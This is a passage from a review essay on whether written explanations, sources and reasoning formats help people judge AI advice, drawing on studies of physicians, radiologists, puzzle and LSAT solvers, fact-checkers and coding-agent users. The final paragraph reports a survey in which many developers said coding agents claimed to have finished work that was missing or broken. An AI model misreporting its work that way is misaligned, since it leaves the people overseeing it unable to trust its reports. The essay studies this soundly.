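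Written reasons raised lay people's confidence by about two points on average, as did the diagnosis alone. But when the classifier was wrong, people's confidence predicted their accuracy less well with written reasons than with the other kinds of help (p < 0.001).

### Family doctors

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. Each photograph showed one of 34 skin conditions, and the physicians typed up to three diagnoses for it, starting with the most likely. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

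Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest with the bare diagnosis and smallest with reasons in words. These two gains differed by 8.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare diagnosis to 4.4 points in favour of the reasons. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. DHInsights reports the same averages from that version and notes that the difference is not significant. Zewe doesn't mention the lack of significance and says that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

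Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. The researchers conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), an article from the lead author's department, Xu suggests this is because experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced readers may treat it as part of the evidence.

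That is plausible, but the accuracy figures hardly test it. People who are right only 11.5% of the time cannot lose 21 percentage points of accuracy. And if a physician would have mistaken a Lyme rash for ringworm, but the AI persuades her that it is eczema, she has followed bad advice without lowering her score, because both diagnoses are wrong.

The physicians also made limited use of the AI's correct advice. The AI was right in about four cases out of five, but after seeing its diagnosis they put the right answer first in only about a third of cases. They therefore put its correct diagnosis first in at most about two fifths of the cases where it was right. More often they included it among their three diagnoses. If a right answer anywhere among the three counts, their accuracy rose from 16% to about 60%. People this reluctant to adopt the AI's answer will avoid many of its errors even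 if they can't recognise them.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task's difficulty. They counted how many people in each group were "deferential," meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Physicians were 6.7 points less likely than students to be deferential (p = 0.04), and Columbia DBMI presents this as evidence that resilience grows with clinical experience.

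However, this measure also counts people as deferential if they ignore the AI but don't know enough to solve the cases it gets wrong. Each physician had two or three such cases. At 11.5% accuracy, about three in four physicians would get all of them wrong without seeing the AI's answer (0.885^2.5 ≈ 0.74). More knowledgeable people would therefore look less deferential even if they were equally willing to follow the AI.

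The findings on confidence are better evidence that physicians could use the reasons. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 among physicians who saw written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy better with written reasons than with the other kinds of help (p = 0.01), which is the opposite of what happened with lay people. The samples were small, since the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight conditions.

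### Who should judge first

The remaining participants saw the AI's diagnosis first, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the diagnosis hidden. According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse outcomes when that diagnosis was wrong. The researchers call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

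The results are weaker than that, since final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people (a gap of 0.5 points) or physicians (2 points). When the AI came first, the share of deferential people was on average 8.4 points higher among lay people, and 19 points higher among physicians who saw reasons in words, but neither increase was statistically significant. The comparison also mixes order with access to the advice, because people who judged first could still see the AI's diagnosis when they gave their final answer, while those who saw the AI's diagnosis first could not.

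Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first may still be sensible, but some evidence points the other way. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterward.

### Radiologists reading scans

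In their own experiment, Spitzer and colleagues varied the form of the AI's advice but did not vary the order. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and gave each the same 20 cases, for 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses without a list of options or a time limit.

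One group worked without AI. The others saw how an early-2024 version of GPT-4 had answered one of three prompts. The first prompt simply asked for a diagnosis and produced the standard output, about 63 words long. The second produced a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The third asked for a step-by-step explanation of the diagnosis and produced about 190 words.

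| | Standard output | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The last two rows show ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation itself was correct. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the 24 radiologists without AI. It did 7.2 points better than the group given the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

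That comparison does not quite isolate the effect of an explanation, because the standard output often contained a brief one. The researchers' example of a standard output mentions a mass in the patient's eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body before suggesting a diagnosis. They call the step-by-step format "chain of thought," but in their example of it, GPT-4 names the diagnosis in the first sentence and then justifies it.

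### One more correct diagnosis

A larger problem is that the groups received different diagnoses. GPT-4 diagnosed the 20 cases afresh for each prompt, and it got 16 right with the step-by-step prompt and 15 with the standard one. That difference could easily be luck, but each case counts for five percentage points of the radiologists' accuracy. If they followed correct advice 90% of the time and never diagnosed a case correctly after wrong advice, the extra correct diagnosis would account for 4.5 of the step-by-step group's 7.2 points. The true contribution is probably smaller, because some radiologists do reach the right diagnosis despite wrong advice.

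Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they ran a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group (p = 0.016). Second, they analysed only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. On these cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without AI, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect.

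The restricted comparison comes closer to testing the explanation alone, but it has little statistical power. Judging by the percentages, it may have included only eight cases. The researchers also note that it excludes cases in which the AI's support made a larger difference. The regression includes those cases, but it uses only 20 cases to separate the effect of the format from that of the diagnosis.

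Other controls weakened the result. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, the researchers describe the advantage over the standard output as significant only at the 10% level. Its size is unclear because the paper prints the same figures for two different comparisons. After they adjusted for decision time and for the length of the AI's output and the radiologists' answers, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points. This adjustment may go too far, since length is part of what distinguishes the step-by-step format.

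The researchers think step-by-step reasoning worked because radiologists could follow it and so detect errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, adds that short answers and bare lists can lead to misplaced confidence. The figures support this for the list but not for the short answers, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard output.

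The main difference was that the step-by-step group followed correct diagnoses more often, and this difference was largest when the explanation contained errors (94% against 81%). If radiologists had been checking each step, faulty steps should have made them hesitate. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and paid little attention to the argument for it.

### Can both studies be right?

Differences in expertise fit the lay people's results, but they don't explain the conflict between the doctors' results, where reasons in words came last for family doctors and step-by-step reasons came first for radiologists. Perhaps explanations help doctors most within their own specialty, since the family doctors clearly lacked the expertise for the task. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* gives this some support. In that study, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9%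 with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (p = 0.013), although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

The tasks also differed, which affects how vulnerable each group appears. Lay people chose between two answers and were usually right unaided, so bad advice could lower their accuracy a lot. Patients who consult a chatbot about an unfamiliar rash face a more open question. Lutton (2026) reports on a study in which people identifying skin conditions from photographs were right 7.9% of the time without AI and 22.8% with it. Wrong advice could barely lower lay people's accuracy on that task, so they would also look resilient by the measure used for the family doctors.

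How an explanation is written may also matter. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V to be as brief as possible and to list only signs it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident. The radiologists in the other study read a longer argument that also drew on the patient's history. Neither study tested both styles on the same readers.

But much of the conflict arises because the two studies made different comparisons. In the skin study, the classifier's diagnosis was the same whichever explanation people saw, and reasons in words did not significantly change average accuracy for lay people or physicians. In the scan study, the clear benefit appeared when the step-by-step group also had slightly better advice, but it was not significant when the advice was equally good. A direct test would add step-by-step reasons to the diagnoses in the standard output, including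 the five wrong ones, and measure whether radiologists still did better.

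## Visual puzzles and law-school logic questions: when readers can check the reasons

The radiologists who read step-by-step reasons also received one more correct diagnosis than those with the standard output, so the effect of the reasons is hard to separate from the effect of the extra correct diagnosis. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, did more to separate the effect of the AI's reasons from that of its answers. In the first of their three experiments, people saw the AI's answer before its explanation. In the other two, separate groups saw different kinds of help, but the AI was right on six questions out of ten in every group. Explanations in words did not measurably change accuracy on visual puzzles but made a large difference on logic questions from the LSAT.

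### The answer first, then the reason

Each puzzle shows eight panels of shapes that change according to hidden rules, and the solver picks the missing ninth panel from eight candidates. Twenty-seven people chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. They earned money for every right answer.

When people saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their average confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 (p = 0.010) but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

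These figures pool two kinds of explanation. In one block of puzzles, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answer and a few lines of reasoning. In the other, DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, gave the answer, and a heat map showed which regions affected its choice. People saw the explanation only after they had decided whether to accept the AI's answer, which put the explanations at a disadvantage. Some of the added confidence may also have come from simply looking again, since nobody got a third look without an explanation.

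The researchers also examined 206 trials in which people initially disagreed with the AI. People who were least sure of their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those who were most sure switched 36% of the time. On balance, the explanations did not make final answers more accurate. When the AI was wrong, the share of final answers that were right was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of three answers.

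### Six right answers out of ten

In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten hard puzzles. One group worked without AI help. Of the other four, one saw only the AI's answer, and the rest saw that answer with an explanation in words, a heat map, or the AI's probability for each of the eight options. In the third experiment, 80 people in four groups of 20 answered ten LSAT questions with four options each. Every group saw ChatGPT-5's answers. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, its stated probabilities, or an expert's explanation. The expert explanations were those Bansal and colleagues had used.

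| Task and help | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation in words | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, bare answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The accuracy column can be calculated from the other two. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the identity gives 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 ≈ 57.0% for puzzles with explanations, and 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 ≈ 72.5% for LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's explanations. Agreement is fairly similar in the two cases, so most of the difference in accuracy comes from how often people recovered from the AI's mistakes.

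Part of that gap comes from the format. Someone who rejects a wrong answer and guesses among the remaining options will be right one time in seven on a puzzle and one time in three on an LSAT question. Comparing groups within a task is therefore safer than comparing results across tasks.

On the puzzles, unaided people scored 24.6% and the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Those four scores did not differ significantly, so the AI's answer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The four groups differed more in how often they corrected the AI's wrong answers, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). People shown explanations corrected about 13 of the 80 wrong answers they saw, and people shown probabilities corrected 30. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

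The groups also worked with different AIs. The explanation group saw Claude's answers, the heat-map and probability groups saw DCNet's, and the bare-answer group saw five from each. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that the AI's answers would be right on six out of ten. One AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's. The probabilities also showed the AI's second choice, which was a useful hint for anyone who doubted its first.

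The researchers calculated that a simple rule would have made better use of DCNet's probabilities than people did. Under this rule, the AI's answer is used when its top choice leads the runner-up by more than ten percentage points, and the person's answer is used otherwise. This would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the same people scored by reading the probabilities themselves.

The LSAT comparison is cleaner, because every group saw answers from the same model. Adding explanations to ChatGPT-5's answers raised accuracy by 24 points (p < 0.001). Higher agreement accounts for 16 of those points and better recovery for the other eight, whereas among the lay people judging moles, reasons had raised agreement but lowered recovery. The group that saw ChatGPT-5's explanations was also the only one to beat the 60% that people could have scored by accepting every answer.

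The evidence on recovery is weaker than the evidence on accuracy because it comes from just four questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong. People who saw its explanations corrected 38 of 80 answers, and people who didn't corrected 22. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. The paper also prints the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. No group answered the LSAT questions unaided either, so it is unclear whether people who saw only the AI's answers did better than they would have alone.

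### Why the logic questions came out differently

In the first version of their paper, then titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen and colleagues warned that explanations in words can make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving joint performance, and sometimes while harming it. That version already included the LSAT results, which did not fit the title well. In the revised version, the researchers conclude that no single form of support works best everywhere and that designers should match it to the task. They now treat their null results with caution, especially those from the small first experiment, and say that they cannot attribute the difference between the tasks to any one factor.

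The researchers originally proposed that reading about a visual puzzle strains working memory because the reader has to turn the sentences back into shapes and positions, whereas an LSAT argument is already in words. This is plausible, but they did not measure mental effort, and the idea does not easily explain the results for the expert explanations. Those were also in words and covered the same LSAT questions, yet people who read them scored 17 points lower than people who read ChatGPT-5's.

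Another possibility, suggested by the prompts, is that the LSAT explanations helped because they commented on the whole question instead of justifying one answer. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the answer it thought best. For the LSAT questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options and showed participants the unedited text. A reader given a wrong recommendation would therefore also have had a comment on the right option to weigh against it.

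### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a more general account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose, not always consciously, between leaving a task to the AI and engaging with it, either by solving the problem alone or by verifying the AI's answer. People weigh the effort of engaging against what they gain by being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes verifying much easier. If reading the reasons takes as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read them.

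The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its choice by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, highlighting the path made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In the largest mazes (50 by 50), which are slow to solve alone, people shown the path followed wrong answers less often than people given only the answer. The second study replaced the highlighting with written directions such as "left, up, right". The directions contain the same information, but the reader has to trace every step on the maze. People who received them over-relied more than people shown the highlighted path, and about as much as people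 given no explanation.

The third study instead made mistakes easier to see. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth study, raising the bonus for each solved maze from one cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance, as the account predicts when a correct answer is worth more.

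The last study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. People repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the answer for 100 credits and solving it with the answer and an explanation for fewer. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

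The answer to a maze is unusually easy to check, because any path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare mazes to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. They argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow this whatever the explanation. In their view, whether an explanation is faithful is largely irrelevant to whether it helps people verify the answer. A perfectly faithful account of which features led an AI to predict that a defendant will reoffend may still give a judge no way to check the prediction.

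The account fits the puzzle experiments reasonably well. A written rule about shapes resembles written directions through a maze, because the reader must match each sentence to the picture. But the account can also be made to fit conflicting results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the LSAT explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues failed because they were too complicated, and Fok and Weld list the same texts among explanations that don't enable verification. Yet ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions later worked better than any of the alternatives tested. The account can't predict which explanations will help if researchers decide how easy an explanation is to check only after seeing whether it helped.

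The account can be partly defended, because how hard an explanation is to check depends on its text as well as on the task. Readers of the expert explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study gained only seven points over the bare answer. ChatGPT-5's comments may have been easier to check, but nobody measured that. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, which is how well a justification lets readers judge whether the answer it supports is correct. If researchers scored each explanation this way in advance, they could run a test that might show the account to be wrong.

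### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources are one way to make checking easier in everyday use. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They drew the questions from books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Each person received four right and four wrong answers from an AI. One right and one wrong answer came alone, one of each came with an explanation, one of each with three links to sources, and one of each with both.

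| Share who gave the AI's answer | Bare answer | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the AI's answers, they agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions on which intuition misleads. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

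Adding an explanation to the sources brought back much of the over-reliance. The explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and lowered recovery from wrong ones by 8.7 points. By the accuracy identity, sources alone would therefore give better results only with an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time. Most people would get better results with both sources and an explanation, but would be worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

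Sources may help because people read them to check the AI's answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click and 19.5% for those without sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit may come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from what people read there. But credibility alone should also have made wrong answers more convincing, and participants agreed with wrong answers less often when they had sources. Some participants probably did check the answers, although those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

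The links in this experiment were real, and the pages behind them were mostly accurate. A citation can also make experts more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted correct AI advice 34% of the time when it lacked a supporting citation and 77% of the time when it had one. But physicians who had started with the right answer resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one. The study did not assign citations at random, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to these gaps.

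Warren and colleagues made checking easier still. Their 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, and could open the evidence behind the verdict in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI also gave an explanation, they used the evidence less, but they went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or thin. This agrees with the account, though it relies on participants' own reports of what they found useful.

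Readers can detect some wrong answers from the explanation alone. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South Americans at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which a rough division shows is about half. People still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). The contradictions arose by accident and involved only three questions, which may have been easier in other respects.

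### An argument or the evidence itself

Checking was slow in an earlier fact-checking experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. One group saw a verdict and an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was right 78% of the time. Another group received ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, nearly 1,900 words in all, and no verdict.

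| Help | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people scored 74% with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, and they spent one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. But on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people with the explanation did worse than people with no help. Since no group saw the verdict without its explanation, the experiment does not show how much of this harm came from the reasons and how much from the verdict.

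People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself, which agrees with the later results on Brazil. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim false while citing facts that made it true. People who also had the paragraphs relied mainly on them.

The effort of checking does not easily explain that last group's results on its own. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the paragraphs, so they evidently did not skip the reading. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, they scored 43%, against 54% for people with the paragraphs alone. With 16 people in each group, the gap may be chance, but it suggests that a confident explanation can influence how people read the evidence as well as whether they read it.

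Arguments for both sides removed people's excess trust in GPT-3.5, but also much of the benefit they got when it was right. This makes it harder to credit the LSAT result to ChatGPT-5's comments on every option. One difference is that Si and colleagues withheld GPT-3.5's verdict from this group and prompted it to defend a false position as well as a true one, which it sometimes did by inventing a fact. The LSAT prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to assess each option and left it free to find fault with any of them.

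Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, again compared argument with evidence, using a newer model. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and about 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by an OpenAI model of why the detail was appropriate. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer errors. This happened even though the model sometimes failed to follow its instructions and explained why a wrong detail was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations in the study.

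## Finding mistakes in a model's written reasoning and in a coding agent's work

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the people who checked extracted details only had to accept or reject each one. Someone who has to correct an AI's work must notice that something is wrong, find the mistake, and know how to fix it. An explanation may help with one of these but not the others.

Suppose a model has to work out how much more a used car costs on credit than in cash. In this invented example, the buyer pays a deposit of 1,200 dollars and then 24 monthly instalments of 350 dollars, and the cash price is 8,900 dollars. The model writes:

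1. The instalments come to 24 × 350 = 8,400 dollars.
2. With the deposit, the buyer pays 8,400 + 1,200 = 9,800 dollars.
3. That is 9,800 − 8,900 = 900 dollars more than the cash price.

The mistake is in step 2, where the sum should be 9,600. Step 3 subtracts correctly and only passes the mistake on. A reader who does the calculation independently and gets 700 dollars has noticed an error but has not yet located it. To repair the solution, the reader has to correct the sum in step 2 and redo the later steps with the new figure.

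### Six ways to write out a solution

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors of this kind to see which formats for writing out a solution make them easiest to find. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 school arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and questions that required combining facts from several passages. GPT-5 answered each one six times, with a different prompt for each format. Of the 140 candidate problems, the researchers kept the 27 that it solved correctly in all six formats.

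The simplest format was a direct answer, and the next simplest was ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A third used a majority vote over five sampled solutions. The other three had more structure: a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a reusable template filled in with the details of the problem.

The researchers then planted one error in each of 42 solutions to nine of the 27 problems and checked every one by hand. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a false premise, meaning a statement that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. For the arithmetic and logic problems, they planted errors in all six formats. For the factual questions, they used only the subproblem and template formats, where they could change a fact without altering the source passages.

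Fifty students each read six solutions to one of these problems, some faulty and some correct. For each solution, they picked the step they thought contained an error or answered "No error" or "I cannot determine". If they picked a step, they also named the kind of error, but they did not have to correct it. Lim and colleagues did not assume that the steps faithfully recorded how GPT-5 had reached its answer, and a false step is an error in the text even if GPT-5 reached its answer some other way.

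| Format | Noticed the error | Picked the right step | Named the kind of error | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.2% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 3 |
| Step by step | 91.7% | 95.5% | 47.6% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Vote among samples | 93.5% | 73.2% | 46.7% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 95.8% | 57.1% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 13 |
| Subproblems | 92.3% | 90.5% | 57.9% | 20.8% | 11 |
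| Template | 96.3% | 52.2% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 7 |

The right-step column includes only people who picked a step, and the kind-of-error column includes only those who picked the right step. Across all formats, the students judged faulty solutions 173 times. They noticed an error in 163 of these cases (94%), picked the right step in 109 (63%), and also named the right kind of error in only 43 (25%).

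The design made errors unusually easy to notice. Each student read six solutions to the same problem, so a faulty one could stand out because it disagreed with the others. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as noticing an error. The figures for naming the kind of error probably underestimate how well students understood the errors. All 12 students who found the faulty step in a plan-based solution labelled it differently from the researchers, which suggests that the labels were unclear.

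### What people preferred

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats even though plain step-by-step reasoning helps them more. The clearest example is the plan-based format, which got the most votes for being helpful overall. Among people who picked a step as the error in a faulty solution, only 12 of 21 picked the right one with the plan-based format, compared with 21 of 22 with step-by-step reasoning. Students also said they would be less likely to verify a plan-based solution than one in any other format.

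Otherwise, their preferences were more sensible than this conclusion suggests. Step-by-step reasoning got only two votes fewer than the plan-based format, and it got the most votes for making errors easiest to detect. The subproblem format got the most votes for locating errors, and it was the second best for that task. The researchers point out that this format had a false-alarm rate 2.7 times that of step-by-step reasoning, but the difference was between five in 24 cases and two in 26, which could easily be chance.

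The gap in locating errors is harder to explain by chance, but the format itself may not have caused it. Each format contained only six or nine planted errors, and some may have been harder to find than others. The six prompts also produced texts that differed in length, wording and detail.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, avoided the second problem by changing only how the reasoning appeared on the screen. They gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read plain text. The others used interactive displays that presented the solution as highlighted text, as lines of simple code, or as a graph linking the quantities. People located the faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the graph, and the other two displays did nearly as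 well as the graph.

Structure can therefore help when it makes the same reasoning easier to follow. The study does not show which feature helped, because all three interactive displays also summarised the problem and gave each quantity its own colour. The displays also raised the share of solutions that people correctly judged right or wrong, from 73.5% to as much as 85.6%. That measure is less informative, because nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%.

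### Are planted errors like real ones?

A planted error may be easier or harder to find than one the model makes by itself. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two kinds, though with AI reviewers instead of people. Twelve language models judged whether code for computer chips met its specifications. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other language models had produced, and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one is in code that a model generated to look right.

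Planted errors can look realistic and still be unrepresentative of real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human judges mistook 164 of 196 AI-generated faulty programs for students' work. The judges found the AI-generated programs more plausible than real students' programs because each usually contained a single recognisable misconception, while real errors were more diffuse. By contrast, *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted contradictions, notes that the insertions may contain unnatural phrases that make them easier to recognise.

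In other ways, natural errors may be easier to find. A model that gets something wrong may hesitate or contradict itself, and people in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues caught wrong explanations mostly by noticing contradictions. A planted error in an otherwise sound solution may come with no such signs. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked about a baseball player's season. The model wrote that it was unsure of a statistic, then repeated the figure as if it were established. A careful reader could have questioned the figure when it first appeared.

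The length of the reasoning probably matters more than any of this. The solutions in the study by Lim and colleagues averaged fewer than four steps, but current models can write reasoning with more than a hundred. Chen and colleagues annotated 13 real examples, which averaged about 156 sentences each. They built a tool that flags suspicious steps and shows which later steps depend on them. It found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct, so a user would have to dismiss about two false flags for every correct one.

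Sixteen people used the tool to decide whether a solution was wrong, where the error was and what caused it. They rated it highest for locating errors, at 6.25 out of 7. One participant who rated it lower for finding causes said that finding them still took a "fair amount of reasoning". These ratings measure how useful people found the tool, not how often they were right.

### Explaining why a coding agent failed

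Tracing a mistake is even harder when the AI also takes actions. In a coding agent, a language model writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. When the agent fails, the log of its reasoning and actions may be hundreds of lines long. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested whether an AI-written report on the log helps people understand the failure.

Joshi ran an agent based on GPT-4 on standard programming exercises and collected 32 failures. A GPT-4 classifier assigned each to a category, such as misunderstanding the problem or running out of attempts. A report then combined a diagram of what the agent had done, a written explanation of the root cause, and recommended fixes.

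Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each studied one failure using only the raw log, one using the log and an explanation from a general chatbot of their choice, and one using the full report. Two experts rated the fixes the participants proposed.

| | Raw log | Log and chatbot's explanation | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause, others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
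| Quality of fix (1–5), developers | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Quality of fix (1–5), others | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Confidence (1–7), developers | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Confidence (1–7), others | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The improvements are large, and developers also needed less time, 3.0 minutes with the report compared with 8.4 with the raw log. But the report stated a root cause and recommended fixes, so participants could answer both questions by repeating what they had read. The expert reviewers noticed that the recommendations had directly shaped the better proposals. The experiment therefore shows that people can understand and use a diagnosis, which is valuable if the diagnosis is right, but not that the report made them better at diagnosing failures.

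In Joshi's study, the classifier put six of the 32 failures in the wrong category, and a report built on a wrong category could send the reader after the wrong cause. Joshi did not test how people responded to wrong reports. This is a serious omission, because the reports nearly doubled developers' confidence, and readers in other experiments often accepted wrong advice that came with reasons.

The scores are hard to interpret. Each developer diagnosed only one failure per condition, and ten answers marked right or wrong cannot average 42%, so Joshi must have given partial credit but does not describe how. In more than half of the 32 failures, the agent ran out of attempts, and the experiment had deliberately limited some runs to one or two. That cause is easy to state and easy to fix by raising the limit, unlike a subtle logic error in the program.

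### How developers check an agent's work

Joshi's participants knew that the agent had failed, but developers at work often have to discover this for themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

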